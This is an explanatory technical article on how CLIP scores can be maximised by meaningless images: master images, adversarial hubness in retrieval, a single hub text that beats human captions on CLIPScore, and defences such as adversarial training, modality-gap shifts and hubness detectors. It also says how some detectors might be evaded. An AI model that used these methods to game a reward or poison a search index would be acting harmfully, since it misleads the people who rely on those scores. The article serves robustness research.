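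Other CLIP models also recognise little in such images. Ganz and Elad (2023) tested this in *CLIPAG* with CLIPDraw, a program that draws curves and adjusts them to raise the CLIP score. They made drawings for 100 prompts and used two other CLIP models to match each drawing to its prompt. When the drawings were made without CLIPDraw's usual safeguards, the two models were right 1 and 2 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing.

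This counts against a strong form of Fort's conclusion. If these drawings resembled the broad concept in any general way, another model that had learned the concept should have recognised them more often. *CLIPAG* tested drawings rather than slightly altered photographs, but *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) similarly says that unrestricted searches over pixels can exploit quirks of one model and produce images that transfer poorly to others.

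### Training CLIP to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the usual defence against small pixel changes. For CLIP, each training step has two parts:

1. Hold the weights fixed and find a small change to the image that lowers its score with its own caption as far as possible.
2. Hold the changed image fixed and adjust the image encoder so that its score with the caption goes back up.

The goal is to find weights θ that do well even under the worst allowed change:

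$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(I,T)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\bigl[1-s_\theta(I+\delta,T)\bigr]$$

Ganz and Elad fine-tuned ViT-B/32 in this way on captioned web images to get more meaningful gradients, and named the result CLIPAG. They did not change the text encoder, and they limited the average change to about 1/255 per pixel value because they worried that larger changes would damage what CLIP had already learned.

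Viewed as an image, ordinary CLIP's gradient is a blocky pattern unrelated to the text. The blocks appear because the encoder divides the image into patches. After the retraining that produced CLIPAG, the gradient shows shapes that fit the text. Averaging ordinary CLIP's gradient over many noisy copies of the image removed the blocks and helped a little, but less than retraining did.

The formula for small changes suggests why. An attacker can lower the score by roughly ε times the total size of the slopes, so training pushes the encoder to make those slopes smaller. The encoder gives up least by shrinking the slopes for faint patterns, which a change of 1/255 can erase or reverse. The outline of a dark mountain against a bright sky survives such a change, so the encoder can still use it. The remaining gradient points towards large shapes and clear differences in colour, which people also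 see. Croce and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

Retraining also made the drawings much more legible. When Ganz and Elad replaced ordinary CLIP with CLIPAG in the CLIPDraw test, the two judging models picked the right prompt 32 and 19 per cent of the time.

Croce and colleagues compared ordinary CLIP with two robust versions they had fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One was trained with TeCoA, which teaches the model to choose the correct ImageNet label for an attacked image. The other was trained with FARE, which uses no text and teaches the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one. With the same text inversion procedure that had produced noise from ordinary CLIP, both robust versions produced images with clearly recognisable features of the paintings and people in the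 prompts.

They also measured the difference on a related task, in which the program searches for an image whose embedding matches that of a given photograph. They ran the search for 100 photographs and used several models to score how similar each result was to its original, including DINO, a vision model with no text encoder.

| Model used for the search | Similarity according to ordinary CLIP | According to FARE | According to DINO |
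|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| TeCoA | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| FARE | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

These are similarities between two images, so the usual ceiling of about 0.3 doesn't apply. By DINO's measure, the photographs had almost no similarity to ordinary CLIP's results and a fair amount to the robust models' results. Ordinary CLIP's scores ranked them the other way round, with 0.99 for the noise and only 0.64 to 0.70 for reconstructions that a person can recognise. A program that maximises ordinary CLIP's similarity can therefore raise its score by turning a recognisable image into noise.

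### What robustness costs

Robust versions of CLIP are usually worse at naming objects in ordinary photographs. Croce and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, for ViT-B/32:

| | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.1 | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet, attacked with changes up to 2/255 | 0.0 | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| Average of 13 other datasets | 70.4 | 53.8 | 46.8 |
| NIGHTS | 85.1 | 91.1 | 91.0 |

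NIGHTS tests whether a model agrees with people about which of two images is more similar to a third. Both robust versions did better on it than ordinary CLIP, so robustness doesn't reduce accuracy on every task. But a CLIP score compares an image with a text, which is much closer to naming objects than to comparing images. On the 13 other datasets, FARE lost 17 points and TeCoA lost 24. TeCoA probably lost more because it was trained using only ImageNet's labels, while FARE was trained to preserve the original embeddings.

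The protection is also partial. FARE's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 16 per cent when the attacker could change each pixel value by 4/255, a change that is still hard to see.

Newer methods appear to gain robustness with less loss of accuracy. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) still calls the trade-off an open problem, but proposes a method, R-Adapt, that loses much less accuracy than standard adversarial fine-tuning. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 66.0 per cent accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 58.4 per cent under attack. In the same comparison, ordinary CLIP got 59.7 and 1.2 per cent, and FARE got 48.8 and 14.0 per cent. On photographs of pets and flowers, the closed-loop method lost only about two points of clean accuracy. These results suggest that large losses are avoidable when the task is to name objects in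 slightly altered photographs. They are weaker evidence about a free search, where the attacker can change the pixels far more.

### Adding the failures to the training data

Ganz and Elad's 2024 model, CLIP-JEM, is trained to compare real photographs with images optimised to match the same captions, a comparison that CLIP's original training lacked. For each caption, they start from random noise and follow the model's gradient to an image that scores high. They add that image to the batch as a wrong answer and train the image encoder to score the real photograph higher. They combine this with adversarial training. The name comes from joint energy models, which learn to give real data a low "energy" and everything else a high one. In CLIP-JEM, the energy is the CLIP score with its sign reversed.

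In the image-editing test, CLIP-JEM gave 0.202 to the edits, 0.181 to the unedited photographs and 0.091 to noise. After attacks of up to 2/255, the scores were 0.195, 0.187 and 0.096. The order was still correct, but the edits' lead over the unedited photographs shrank by more than half, so a slightly stronger attack might remove it.

Ganz and Elad also mixed Imagic's edits with random noise. Ordinary CLIP's scores rose as noise was added, until the mix was about 45 per cent noise, whereas CLIP-JEM's scores fell as the noise increased.

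Free searches also produced more realistic images. Ganz and Elad measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID means more realistic images. Starting from noise and taking 50 steps, CLIP-JEM reached an FID of 26.7, while a version of CLIPAG with the same architecture and training set-up reached 82.0. CLIPAG's FID fell to 47.6 when each step used many randomly altered copies of the image, but CLIP-JEM got its score without this technique. The largest CLIP-JEM model reached 23.4, compared with 9.1 for GigaGAN, the best dedicated image generator in the comparison.

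The CLIP score would have ranked two of these models in the wrong order for realism. With ordinary ViT-B/32 as the scorer, the CLIPAG images with an FID of 47.6 averaged 0.334, while CLIP-JEM's more realistic images averaged 0.317. Ganz and Elad think the altered copies lead to images that match the text closely but look unrealistic.

CLIP-JEM learned from images that its own short searches found during training. Longer or different searches could still find high-scoring images that training never penalised. The attacks in the editing test can't show whether such images exist, because they barely change the picture.

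### Recognisable images from ordinary CLIP

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognisable images without retraining CLIP at all. They changed how the program stores the image. Instead of one grid of pixels, it keeps a stack of layers $P_r$ with resolutions from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224, enlarges them all to full size and adds them together:

$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Bigl(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Bigr)$$

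The tanh function keeps every pixel within the valid range. The program follows the gradient of the CLIP score for 100 steps, updating all layers at once.

This doesn't rule out any noise image, because the finest layer alone can represent every picture the old method could. If the stack includes every resolution, it has about 11.3 million adjustable numbers, 75 times as many as the image itself. But the stack changes how fast different patterns grow. One cell in a coarse layer controls a whole block of pixels, so its slope is roughly the sum of their slopes. The cell changes quickly when those slopes all have the same sign, but they mostly cancel out when they alternate between positive and negative, as they would for a fine noise pattern. Broad shapes therefore grow faster, and the search tends to reach a high score through them.

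Fort and Whitaker's examples include volcanic eruptions in Iceland, the English city of Cambridge on a winter night, and national flags, which they describe as far from perfect but clearly recognisable. The generated image they analysed also has statistics similar to those of natural images, with most of the contrast in large shapes and progressively less in fine detail. The program also shifted the image at random and added noise at each step, and Fort and Whitaker report that both the layers and these random changes were needed. They also averaged over three CLIP models, but say that one is enough.

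The method's results vary in quality between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a full theory of why the layers prevent noise so well.

### Whether the concept is there

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* is good evidence that CLIP has learned what a volcanic eruption looks like. The method uses no image generator or example pictures, and its preference for broad shapes contains no information about volcanoes, so the details that make the image recognisable must come from CLIP's weights.

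The robust models are slightly weaker evidence about ordinary CLIP, because fine-tuning changed their weights. But fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught them what a particular painting looks like. FARE used no text and made only two passes through ImageNet, whose labels are mostly animals and everyday objects. Croce and colleagues conclude that CLIP memorised the paintings and people during its original training.

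None of this shows that a high score is good evidence that an image depicts a volcano. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that share one embedding as a mixture of recognisable pictures and noise. On this view, CLIP's concept of a volcano includes real volcanoes and many images that look like nothing. It is fair to say that CLIP has the concept but bounds it badly, so the answer to the question from the alignment debate is a qualified no. Ordinary CLIP can help produce an image that looks like a cat, but a search that optimises only the score will usually produce one that doesn't.

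The boundary is also poor among images that look natural. Fort and Whitaker had to give a negative weight to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the program from spelling out the prompt in the picture, and to "multiple exposure" to stop several images from appearing on top of one another. Both problems arose even though the layers had already steered the search away from noise, so a person still had to notice and correct each one.

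Recognisability is also a fairly low standard. Much of the evidence consists of selected examples printed next to their prompts, and it is easier to see Cambridge in a blurry picture after reading the word. A recognisable image can also miss part of its description. Ganz and Elad tested CLIP-JEM on prompts that combine several objects and properties. The version with an FID of 26.7 scored 0.57 on colours, ahead of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 at 0.51, but only 0.08 on spatial relations between objects, against 0.13 for Stable Diffusion 2. Ganz and Elad attribute the low spatial score to CLIP's known difficulty with spatial relations, which a better search can't fix.

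## Can one meaningless image match many captions?

Yes, Freiberger and colleagues made an image that looks like noise and has a CLIP score of about 0.54 with each of the ten painting titles discussed earlier. The real paintings score only about 0.3 with their own titles, so a CLIP search for any of these titles would return the noise image instead of the painting.

They named such images CLIPMasterPrints, after synthetic "master" fingerprints that match large numbers of real fingerprints and can fool scanners.

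### Raising the lowest score

A search for a master image has to raise many scores at once. It could maximise their average, but an image can have a high average because it matches a few captions extremely well and the rest badly. Freiberger and colleagues therefore maximised the lowest score:

$$\max_I\;\min_{k}\;s(I,T_k)$$

At each step, the program finds the caption $T_k$ with the lowest score and changes the image to raise that score, so the target caption can change from one step to the next.

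They tried three ways of searching:

1. **Gradient ascent from a random image.** This is the free search described in the previous section, with many captions instead of one. It needs access to CLIP's weights.
2. **Evolutionary search.** The program proposes a batch of images, has CLIP score them, and uses the scores to propose a better batch. This works without the weights, but it can't handle hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The program instead varies 7,056 numbers, which the decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a picture. It ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 images, or more than 550,000 images in total.
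3. **Altering an existing picture.** The program follows the gradient but may change each pixel value by at most 15 of the 255 brightness levels. The result still resembles the original picture, with some visible artefacts. Limits of 10 levels or fewer gave poor results.

| Image | Scores with the ten titles | Score with "Random noise image" |
|---|---|---|
| Real paintings, each with its own title | 0.27–0.33 | 0.12–0.18 |
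| Ordinary random noise | 0.12–0.18 | 0.28 |
| Master image, gradient ascent | 0.54–0.55 | 0.24 |
| Master image, altered picture | 0.45–0.49 | 0.22 |
| Master image, evolutionary search | 0.32–0.38 | 0.27 |

Even the evolved image, the weakest of the three, scores higher than nine of the paintings and ties with *Las Meninas* at two decimals. Of the eleven captions, only "Random noise image" accurately describes the gradient-ascent image, yet it gets the lowest CLIP score for that image. The search didn't target this caption.

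The pattern that gives the master images their high scores is spread over the whole image, not split into regions that each match a different painting. Freiberger and colleagues blurred one small square at a time, about 5 per cent of the image, and measured the change in score. Blurring any part of a master image lowered its scores by 0.1 to 0.2, whichever title they tested.

A master image does more harm when CLIP is used to compare images for a fixed text than when it is used to compare texts for a fixed image. When ten titles are compared for the noise-like image, their scores are nearly tied. When images are compared for the title "Mona Lisa", the master image scores 0.55 and the painting 0.32. At a scale factor of 100, that difference makes the master image billions of times as probable as the painting. Image search and best-of-many selection are both vulnerable because they compare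 images for a fixed text.

### From 25 classes to a thousand

Freiberger and colleagues also made master images to match the names of 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They then counted the real photographs that scored lower than the master image on their own class name.

| Search method | Photographs beaten in the 25 targeted classes | Photographs beaten in the other 975 classes |
|---|---|---|
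| Gradient ascent | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Altered picture | 99.76% | 88.6% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 74.0% |

There are 50 test photographs per class, so the gradient-ascent image lost to just one photograph out of 1,250.

The result for the other 975 classes is more surprising, because the search never used their names. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that many of these classes are related in meaning to the targeted ones. To test this, they took the nouns "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument" and searched for an image that matched half of the narrower terms under each one. With a few exceptions, the other half scored only slightly lower.

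This shows that the effect spreads to related terms, but the test included no unrelated terms for comparison. Some of the effect may have little to do with meaning. For example, all three master images scored at least 0.22 with "Random noise image", while no painting scored above 0.18.

Scores fell only gradually as the number of targeted classes grew. Images aimed at all 1,000 class names still scored at least as high as most of the real photographs.

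Other models had the same weakness. Altered pictures clearly outscored real photographs on SigLIP and on BLIP, a 2022 model that also learns to match images with text. A version of CLIP with a different type of image encoder, a ResNet, did somewhat better, but its master images still scored about as high as real photographs.

SigLIP's yes-or-no training questions evidently don't prevent master images, probably because such images don't appear in its training data either.

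### Later searches

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, replaced the lowest score with a sum of three terms, which the program minimises:

$$-\operatorname{mean}_k s(I,T_k)+\alpha\operatorname{Var}_k s(I,T_k)+\beta\,P(I)$$

The first term raises the average score, and the second penalises differences between captions, so the image can't score well on only a few. The third, $P(I)$, penalises pixel values outside a chosen range. The search starts from a picture of sunflowers. Chen and colleagues say the images keep good visual quality, but nothing in the formula requires the result to stay close to the sunflowers.

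They report an average gain in CLIP score of 42.7 per cent for the ten painting titles and 27.3 per cent for ImageNet classes, but don't make the baseline clear. The baseline can hardly be the scores of the real paintings, because the best score for the "Mona Lisa" title was 0.709, more than twice the painting's 0.32.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, tested how a master image affects an image search. They used 25,000 captions as queries to search 5,000 photographs with ImageBind, a model that extends CLIP's approach to sound and other kinds of data. To make the master image, they changed each pixel value in an ordinary picture by at most 16 levels to move its embedding towards the average embedding of 100 captions.

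The altered picture ranked first for more than 21,000 of the 25,000 captions. Without it, no ordinary photograph ranked first for more than 102. Adding it cut the share of searches that ranked a correct photograph first from 48.4 to 10.9 per cent. On an open version of CLIP, the altered picture ranked first for 84.4 per cent of the captions.

These results suggest that the effect extends well beyond closely related words, since an image built from 100 random captions also matched thousands of others. However, all of these captions described everyday photographs. When Zhang and colleagues built the image from captions for bird photographs, it ranked first for only 4.8 per cent of the everyday captions.

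Master images also transfer poorly to models unlike those they were built on. Images built on other models ranked first for about 76 per cent of captions when one of those models had an image encoder similar to the target model's, and for 0.2 per cent or less otherwise.

One meaningless text can also match many images. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, averaged the embeddings of many photographs and trained a model to write texts with a given embedding. They then replaced pieces of the best text one at a time to raise its average score.

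The text found for ViT-B/32 begins "today color photo" and continues with fragments such as "dishstaged". Its average CLIPScore on a standard set of photographs was 0.842, compared with 0.759 for human-written captions. (Without the factor of 2.5, these are 0.34 and 0.30.) By this metric, a captioning system could beat human writers by giving every photograph the same meaningless text. Searches for nine other models also produced meaningless text that beat the human captions. On a second set, with photographs less like those used in the search, the meaningless text scored higher for five of the ten models.

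### Moving images and texts closer together

Freiberger and colleagues suspected that the modality gap makes master images possible, because it limits how high a real photograph can score but may not limit an unnatural image in the same way. They therefore tried to narrow the gap by subtracting $\lambda g$ from every image embedding and adding $\lambda g$ to every text embedding, where $g$ is the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. They chose $\lambda = 0.25$, which halves the distance between the two averages, to keep CLIP's accuracy as close to the original as possible.

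This table gives the percentage of real photographs that each master image beat in its 25 targeted classes:

| Search method | Found on original CLIP, tested on original | Found on original, tested on shifted | Found on shifted, tested on shifted | Found on shifted, tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% | 76.6% |
| Altered picture | 99.76% | 1.9% | 44.6% | 52.9% |
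| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 1.3% | 38.6% | 48.6% |

The shift makes existing master images nearly useless, but a new search on the shifted model finds others that work fairly well. The 63.2 per cent figure measures the repair better, because anyone who knows about the shift can include it in the search. The new images work even better on the original model (last column), so an attacker needn't know whether the repair is in use.

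The drop to 63.2 per cent is a real improvement for image search, because an image that scores higher than 63 per cent of the photographs in a class would usually appear among them instead of first. The drop is much less reassuring for a reward, since a meaningless image would still score higher than a typical real photograph.

A larger shift might help more, but it has a cost. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, applied the same kind of shift to CLIP on ten image-classification datasets. Accuracy rose at first and then fell as the shift grew. If $x$ is an image embedding and $t$ a text embedding, the new score, before rescaling the vectors to length 1, is

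$$(x-\lambda g)\cdot(t+\lambda g)=x\cdot t+\lambda\,x\cdot g-\lambda\,g\cdot t-\lambda^2\|g\|^2$$

The third term favours some class names over others, whatever the image shows. At the worst setting, the shift made 33,804 correct answers wrong and only 5,238 wrong answers correct. On average, two thirds of the new errors in a dataset were images assigned to just five classes. Too large a shift therefore creates a similar problem on the text side, where a few class names match too many images.

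Chowers and colleagues avoid this by first removing from $g$ every direction in which the texts differ from one another. The third term is then the same for every text, so CLIP still chooses the same label. This version closed the gap without losing accuracy, and CLIP's answers became more stable when the researchers added random noise to the embeddings, rounded them or rephrased the text. The second term still differs between images, so this shift could also push master images down the rankings, but Chowers and colleagues didn't test it against images optimised to score high.

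An attacker may also be able to get around this kind of repair. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) altered photographs to match a chosen class name while keeping their embeddings about as far along the gap as those of ordinary images. The second term depends on position along the gap, so these images might still match the class name after the shift. Sawai and Zhou targeted one class at a time and didn't test this.

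Keeping the embedding on the image side made the attack better at fooling a captioning system built on CLIP. The system produced a caption close to the target class for 57.4 per cent of the images, compared with 44.0 per cent when the search optimised only for similarity.

Freiberger and colleagues also retrained CLIP to match both noise and master images to a special "off-manifold" label. The original master image then scored low, but a new search found another that scored as high as real photographs. CLIP-JEM, described in the previous section, builds on a similar idea.

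### Detecting master images

Another option is to filter out suspicious images without changing CLIP. Freiberger and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise the artefacts in altered pictures, and it classified 99.01 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly. All the master images in this test came from the third search method, run on a small CLIP model for only 100 steps, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would catch noise-like or evolved images, or pictures altered to fool a different model.

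Half of the test images were master images, which would be rare in a real collection. If the classifier's errors were split evenly between master images and ordinary pictures, it would wrongly flag about 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, or about 10,000 in a collection of a million.

Chen and colleagues found a simpler way to detect their optimised images, which is to convert them to greyscale. This lowered their CLIP scores by an average of 63.2 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for the original images. Their detector flags an image if its score falls by more than both a set amount and a set proportion. It reached 91 per cent accuracy on photographs from 25 ImageNet classes.

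The 91 per cent comes from a rather easy test. Chen and colleagues optimised each photograph for its own class name, so these weren't master images, and they adjusted the two thresholds to fit the results. They acknowledge that it is hard to show that the method works in general. An obvious way to evade the detector is to search only among grey images. Converting those to greyscale changes nothing, so the detector would never flag them, although nobody seems to have tested how high such images can score.

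A more direct approach is to look for images that score high with unrelated captions, since this is what makes a master image useful. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that keeps a bank of typical search queries and lowers the score of any image that ranks high for too many of them. It cut the share of captions for which their altered image ranked first from 85.1 per cent to zero, and made ordinary searches slightly more accurate.

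The defence takes a lot of computation because the adjustments must be recomputed whenever the collection changes. It also largely fails against images aimed at one topic. Zhang and colleagues built images for groups of captions with similar meanings. These images ranked first for 100 per cent of the captions in their group without the defence and 95.3 per cent with it.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to find planted items. The program runs many varied queries and looks for items that come up unusually often, especially for unrelated topics. It found 90 per cent of the planted items when it flagged 0.2 per cent of the collection, and all of them at 0.4 per cent. This general scan missed items aimed at one topic, but the program found them when it scanned each topic separately.

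## What do high-scoring meaningless images show about how CLIP separates concepts?

High-scoring meaningless images show that CLIP separates concepts without drawing a closed boundary around any of them. A list of captions divides all possible image embeddings into regions, one per caption, so every image falls into one of them, even pure noise. Inside a region, the score keeps rising well beyond the area where real photographs lie.

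CLIP's training objective only compares captions and images with one another, which partly explains why meaningless images can score highly. It can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP learns a fixed threshold for a match and has the same weakness.

### Regions with flat walls

Take a list of captions whose embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_n$ have length 1, and let $z$ be the embedding of an image. The concept region of caption $j$ contains every $z$ for which caption $j$ scores at least as high as each other caption $k$:

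$$R_j=\{z:\; z\cdot(t_j-t_k)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } k\neq j\}$$

Each condition compares two captions. The embeddings that score equally with both form a flat surface through the origin, and caption $j$ scores higher on one side and caption $k$ on the other. The region is where all the conditions hold. It is a cone, because making $z$ longer multiplies all its scores by the same factor and doesn't change which caption scores highest.

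Some caption always scores highest, so the regions fill the whole space and meet only at the walls, with no region for "none of these". Among the ten painting titles that Freiberger and colleagues used, their random noise image falls in the region of "Mona Lisa", with a score of 0.18. At a scale factor of 100, CLIP gives that title a probability of about 78 per cent.

If we add the caption "Random noise image", the noise scores 0.28 with it and falls in the new caption's region. The probability of "Mona Lisa" drops below 0.01 per cent, although the image and its embedding have not changed. A new caption adds a boundary to every existing region, so it can only make those regions smaller.

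Rewording the captions also moves the boundaries CLIP draws between classes. Chowers and colleagues show a photograph that CLIP labels correctly when the choices are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog". When the choices are "photograph of the dog" and "photograph of the frog", CLIP chooses the frog. They report that such rewording can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6 per cent.

They attribute this sensitivity to the modality gap, meaning that CLIP embeds photographs far from captions. A small change in two caption embeddings slightly tilts the boundary between them, and at the distance where the photographs lie, that tilt moves the boundary a long way.

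### Where the score is highest

The CLIP score of an image with caption $j$ is $z\cdot t_j$, where $z$ and $t_j$ are the image and caption embeddings, both of length 1. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two embeddings are equal. That point lies inside the caption's own region, but a photograph that matches the caption well scores only about 0.3, so its embedding is roughly 70 degrees away from the caption's. The score rises all the way from the photograph's embedding to the caption's, and it doesn't indicate where images stop being realistic.

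We can split the score into two parts, using the average $\bar t$ of all the caption embeddings in the list:

$$z\cdot t_j = z\cdot\bar t + z\cdot(t_j-\bar t)$$

The first part of the score is the same for every caption, so only the second part determines which caption scores highest. A reward based on the raw score includes both parts.

Applying this to the published scores for the ten painting titles shows how differently a painting and a master image earn their scores with "Mona Lisa":

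| Image | Shared part | Part specific to "Mona Lisa" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painting | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Random noise | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Master image, gradient ascent | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Master image, altered picture | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |

The shared part of the score is almost the same for the painting and the noise. The painting scores higher because of the part that separates its title from the other titles. The master images get almost all of their score from the shared part.

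For any image, the specific parts add up to zero over the list, so they can't be positive for every caption. Subtracting the shared part would therefore rule out an image that scores high with every caption. Goal-baseline regularisation, a technique for reinforcement-learning rewards, uses a related idea. But a search for a single caption could still move toward the direction $t_j-\bar t$, and there may be no real photographs near that direction either.

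### One point close to ten captions

The following calculation illustrates how high one image could score with many captions at once. It doesn't come from a published paper. Suppose there are $n$ captions and every pair has the same cosine similarity $r$. Let $S$ be the sum of their embeddings, which points in the same direction as their average.

1. The dot product of any one caption with $S$ is $1+(n-1)r$, because the caption contributes 1 and each of the others contributes $r$.
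2. Adding this up over all the captions gives the squared length of $S$, which is $n\,[1+(n-1)r]$.
3. Dividing the dot product by the length of $S$ gives the cosine similarity of each caption with the average direction:

$$\cos(t_j,S)=\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{n}}$$

| Similarity between captions | 10 captions | 25 captions | 1,000 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.316 | 0.200 | 0.032 |
| r = 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.482 | 0.448 |
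| r = 0.5 | 0.742 | 0.721 | 0.707 |

If the embeddings of ten captions were at right angles to one another, an image embedding in their average direction would score 0.316 with each, about as much as a true match. If each pair of captions had a similarity of 0.5, the image would score 0.742 with each. The second case is realistic for everyday captions, since Liang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.51 among 5,000 of them.

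All ten scores are equal at this point, so it lies on the border that the ten regions share. Used as a classifier, CLIP gives each caption a probability of 10 per cent there, even though the raw score suggests an excellent match with all ten.

No image can score higher than this on its worst-matching caption, because the lowest of several scores can't exceed their average, and the average is highest when the image embedding points in the direction of the average caption embedding. This limit also holds when the similarities between captions differ, if $r$ is their average.

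The master image that Freiberger and colleagues made by gradient ascent has an average score of 0.54 with the ten painting titles. Given the limit, the titles must have an average similarity to one another of at least about 0.22. If they had been at right angles to one another, no image could have scored above 0.316 with all of them.

The limits in the table may also explain why scores fall so slowly when a master image targets more captions. At a similarity of 0.5, increasing the number of captions from ten to a thousand lowers the limit by less than 0.04.

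The calculation only concerns embeddings, and some points in the embedding space may not correspond to any picture. But the experiments show that searches can find pictures whose embeddings are close enough to these points to score highly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, altered a picture to move its embedding toward such an average, and it ranked first for most captions. They describe their method as exploiting hubness, the natural tendency of some points in high-dimensional spaces to be close to unusually many others.

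### Comparing images for a fixed text

Concept regions show which caption scores highest for a given image. A CLIP reward instead compares images against a fixed text, so an image only has to score higher than the other images, whether or not it is clearly inside the region for that text.

The caption-to-image half of CLIP's loss trains this comparison only on web images, not on images that a program has optimised for the text.

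A model can therefore classify photographs very well and still be a poor reward. For example, if the modality gap is at right angles to all the differences between captions, as in Chowers and colleagues' proof, moving an image along the gap changes its score with every caption by the same amount. The image's reward changes but its label doesn't, so a test of classification accuracy would miss the change.

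### Why photographs lie so far from their captions

Master images depend on real photographs scoring low with their own captions. If each photograph scored above 0.742, no single image could outscore ten of them at once on captions with a pairwise similarity of 0.5. The cause of the modality gap is therefore relevant to why master images are possible.

Part of the gap exists before training, because each untrained encoder maps its inputs into its own narrow cone. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between pairs of outputs from an untrained ResNet, a standard type of image network, and found the cone even when the inputs were noise.

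Training also helps keep the gap open. Liang and colleagues moved the embeddings of 5,000 photographs and their captions towards each other and recalculated the loss at each distance. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. This effect disappeared at higher temperatures, and fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap.

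Starting with almost no gap reduces the final gap but doesn't prevent it. The final gap was 0.75 after such a start and 1.30 after an ordinary random start.

A small simulation suggested one reason why training keeps the modality gap open. Liang and colleagues placed six image–text pairs on a sphere and arranged two of them so that each image was closer to the other pair's text than to its own. Closing the gap then raised the loss at a low temperature, but not when they removed the mismatch. Six pairs are weak evidence about a model trained on 400 million, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of most explanations of the gap.

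Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, studied the embeddings before CLIP scales them to length 1. The image embeddings lie on a thin shell shaped like a stretched sphere, and the text embeddings lie on another. Neither shell is centred at the origin. Two of the 512 numbers in each embedding were enough to separate all the images from all the texts in their dataset.

They also found that, within each shell, common scenes and ordinary captions lie close to the average direction, while unusual ones lie further from it. Conformity, their term for an item's average similarity to all other items of its kind, had a correlation of 0.9998 with the item's similarity to the average direction. A correlation this high is expected, because for vectors of length 1, the average of an item's dot products with the others is its dot product with their average.

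Levi and Gilboa argue that this arrangement helps CLIP deal with ambiguous training examples. A caption such as "a man on a street" may fit several images in a batch, but the loss counts only one as correct. Placing common items near the average makes CLIP less confident about them, which reduces the penalty for such errors. To test this, they moved all the image embeddings towards or away from the origin. Moving them towards the origin lowered the loss for pairs that CLIP matched correctly and raised it for the others. The total loss was lowest close to the position CLIP had learned.

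On this view, the gap exists because an image and its caption may not be equally common. A familiar scene can have an unusual caption, and separate shells let CLIP place each at its own distance from the average. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) attributes the gap to a related cause, that captions leave out much of what the images show. It also treats the gap as a symptom of changes that make CLIP's predictions less certain.

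If these explanations are right, CLIP's training favours giving ambiguous photographs moderate similarity to many captions. A master image would be an extreme case, except that it is close to the average caption and not just to the average image.

But ambiguous data is probably not the only cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the causes proposed in earlier papers and still found a gap after training, so it suggests the name "contrastive gap". Mager and colleagues found a gap between two identical encoders that both processed images, and they think it arises because the encoders share no weights. Training can lower the similarity of wrong pairs by pushing all of one encoder's embeddings away from all of the other's.

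Their remedy is to mix the two kinds of data, so that the loss compares an image with other images as well as with captions. If the images drift away from the captions, an image will be closer to unrelated images than to its own caption, and the loss will go up. When they fine-tuned CLIP this way, the gap shrank, retrieval stayed about as accurate as with the standard loss, and classification improved. CLIP therefore doesn't seem to need its full gap to work well on ordinary images.

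### SigLIP as a test of the explanation

If master images existed only because CLIP's training is relative, a model with an absolute standard should resist them. SigLIP provides a test. It multiplies the similarity $s_{ij}$ of image $i$ and caption $j$ by a learned scale $a$, adds a learned bias $b$, and turns the result into the probability that the two belong together:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(a\,s_{ij}+b))}$$

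The loss adds up the errors over all the pairs in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\log p_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\log(1-p_{ij})\Bigr]$$

The probability passes 50 per cent at a similarity of $-b/a$.

Zhai and colleagues added the bias to keep wrong combinations from dominating the first steps of training, since a batch of about 16,000 pairs contains 268 million of them. They start with $a=10$ and $b=-10$, so a pair with a similarity of zero has a match probability of about 0.005 per cent. In a small-scale comparison, the bias raised ImageNet accuracy from 62 to 63 per cent.

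*Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the image-to-caption half of CLIP's loss can approach zero if each image has its own similarity threshold, with its true caption scoring above the threshold and all other captions below. SigLIP's loss can approach zero only if a single threshold separates matching from mismatched pairs across all images.

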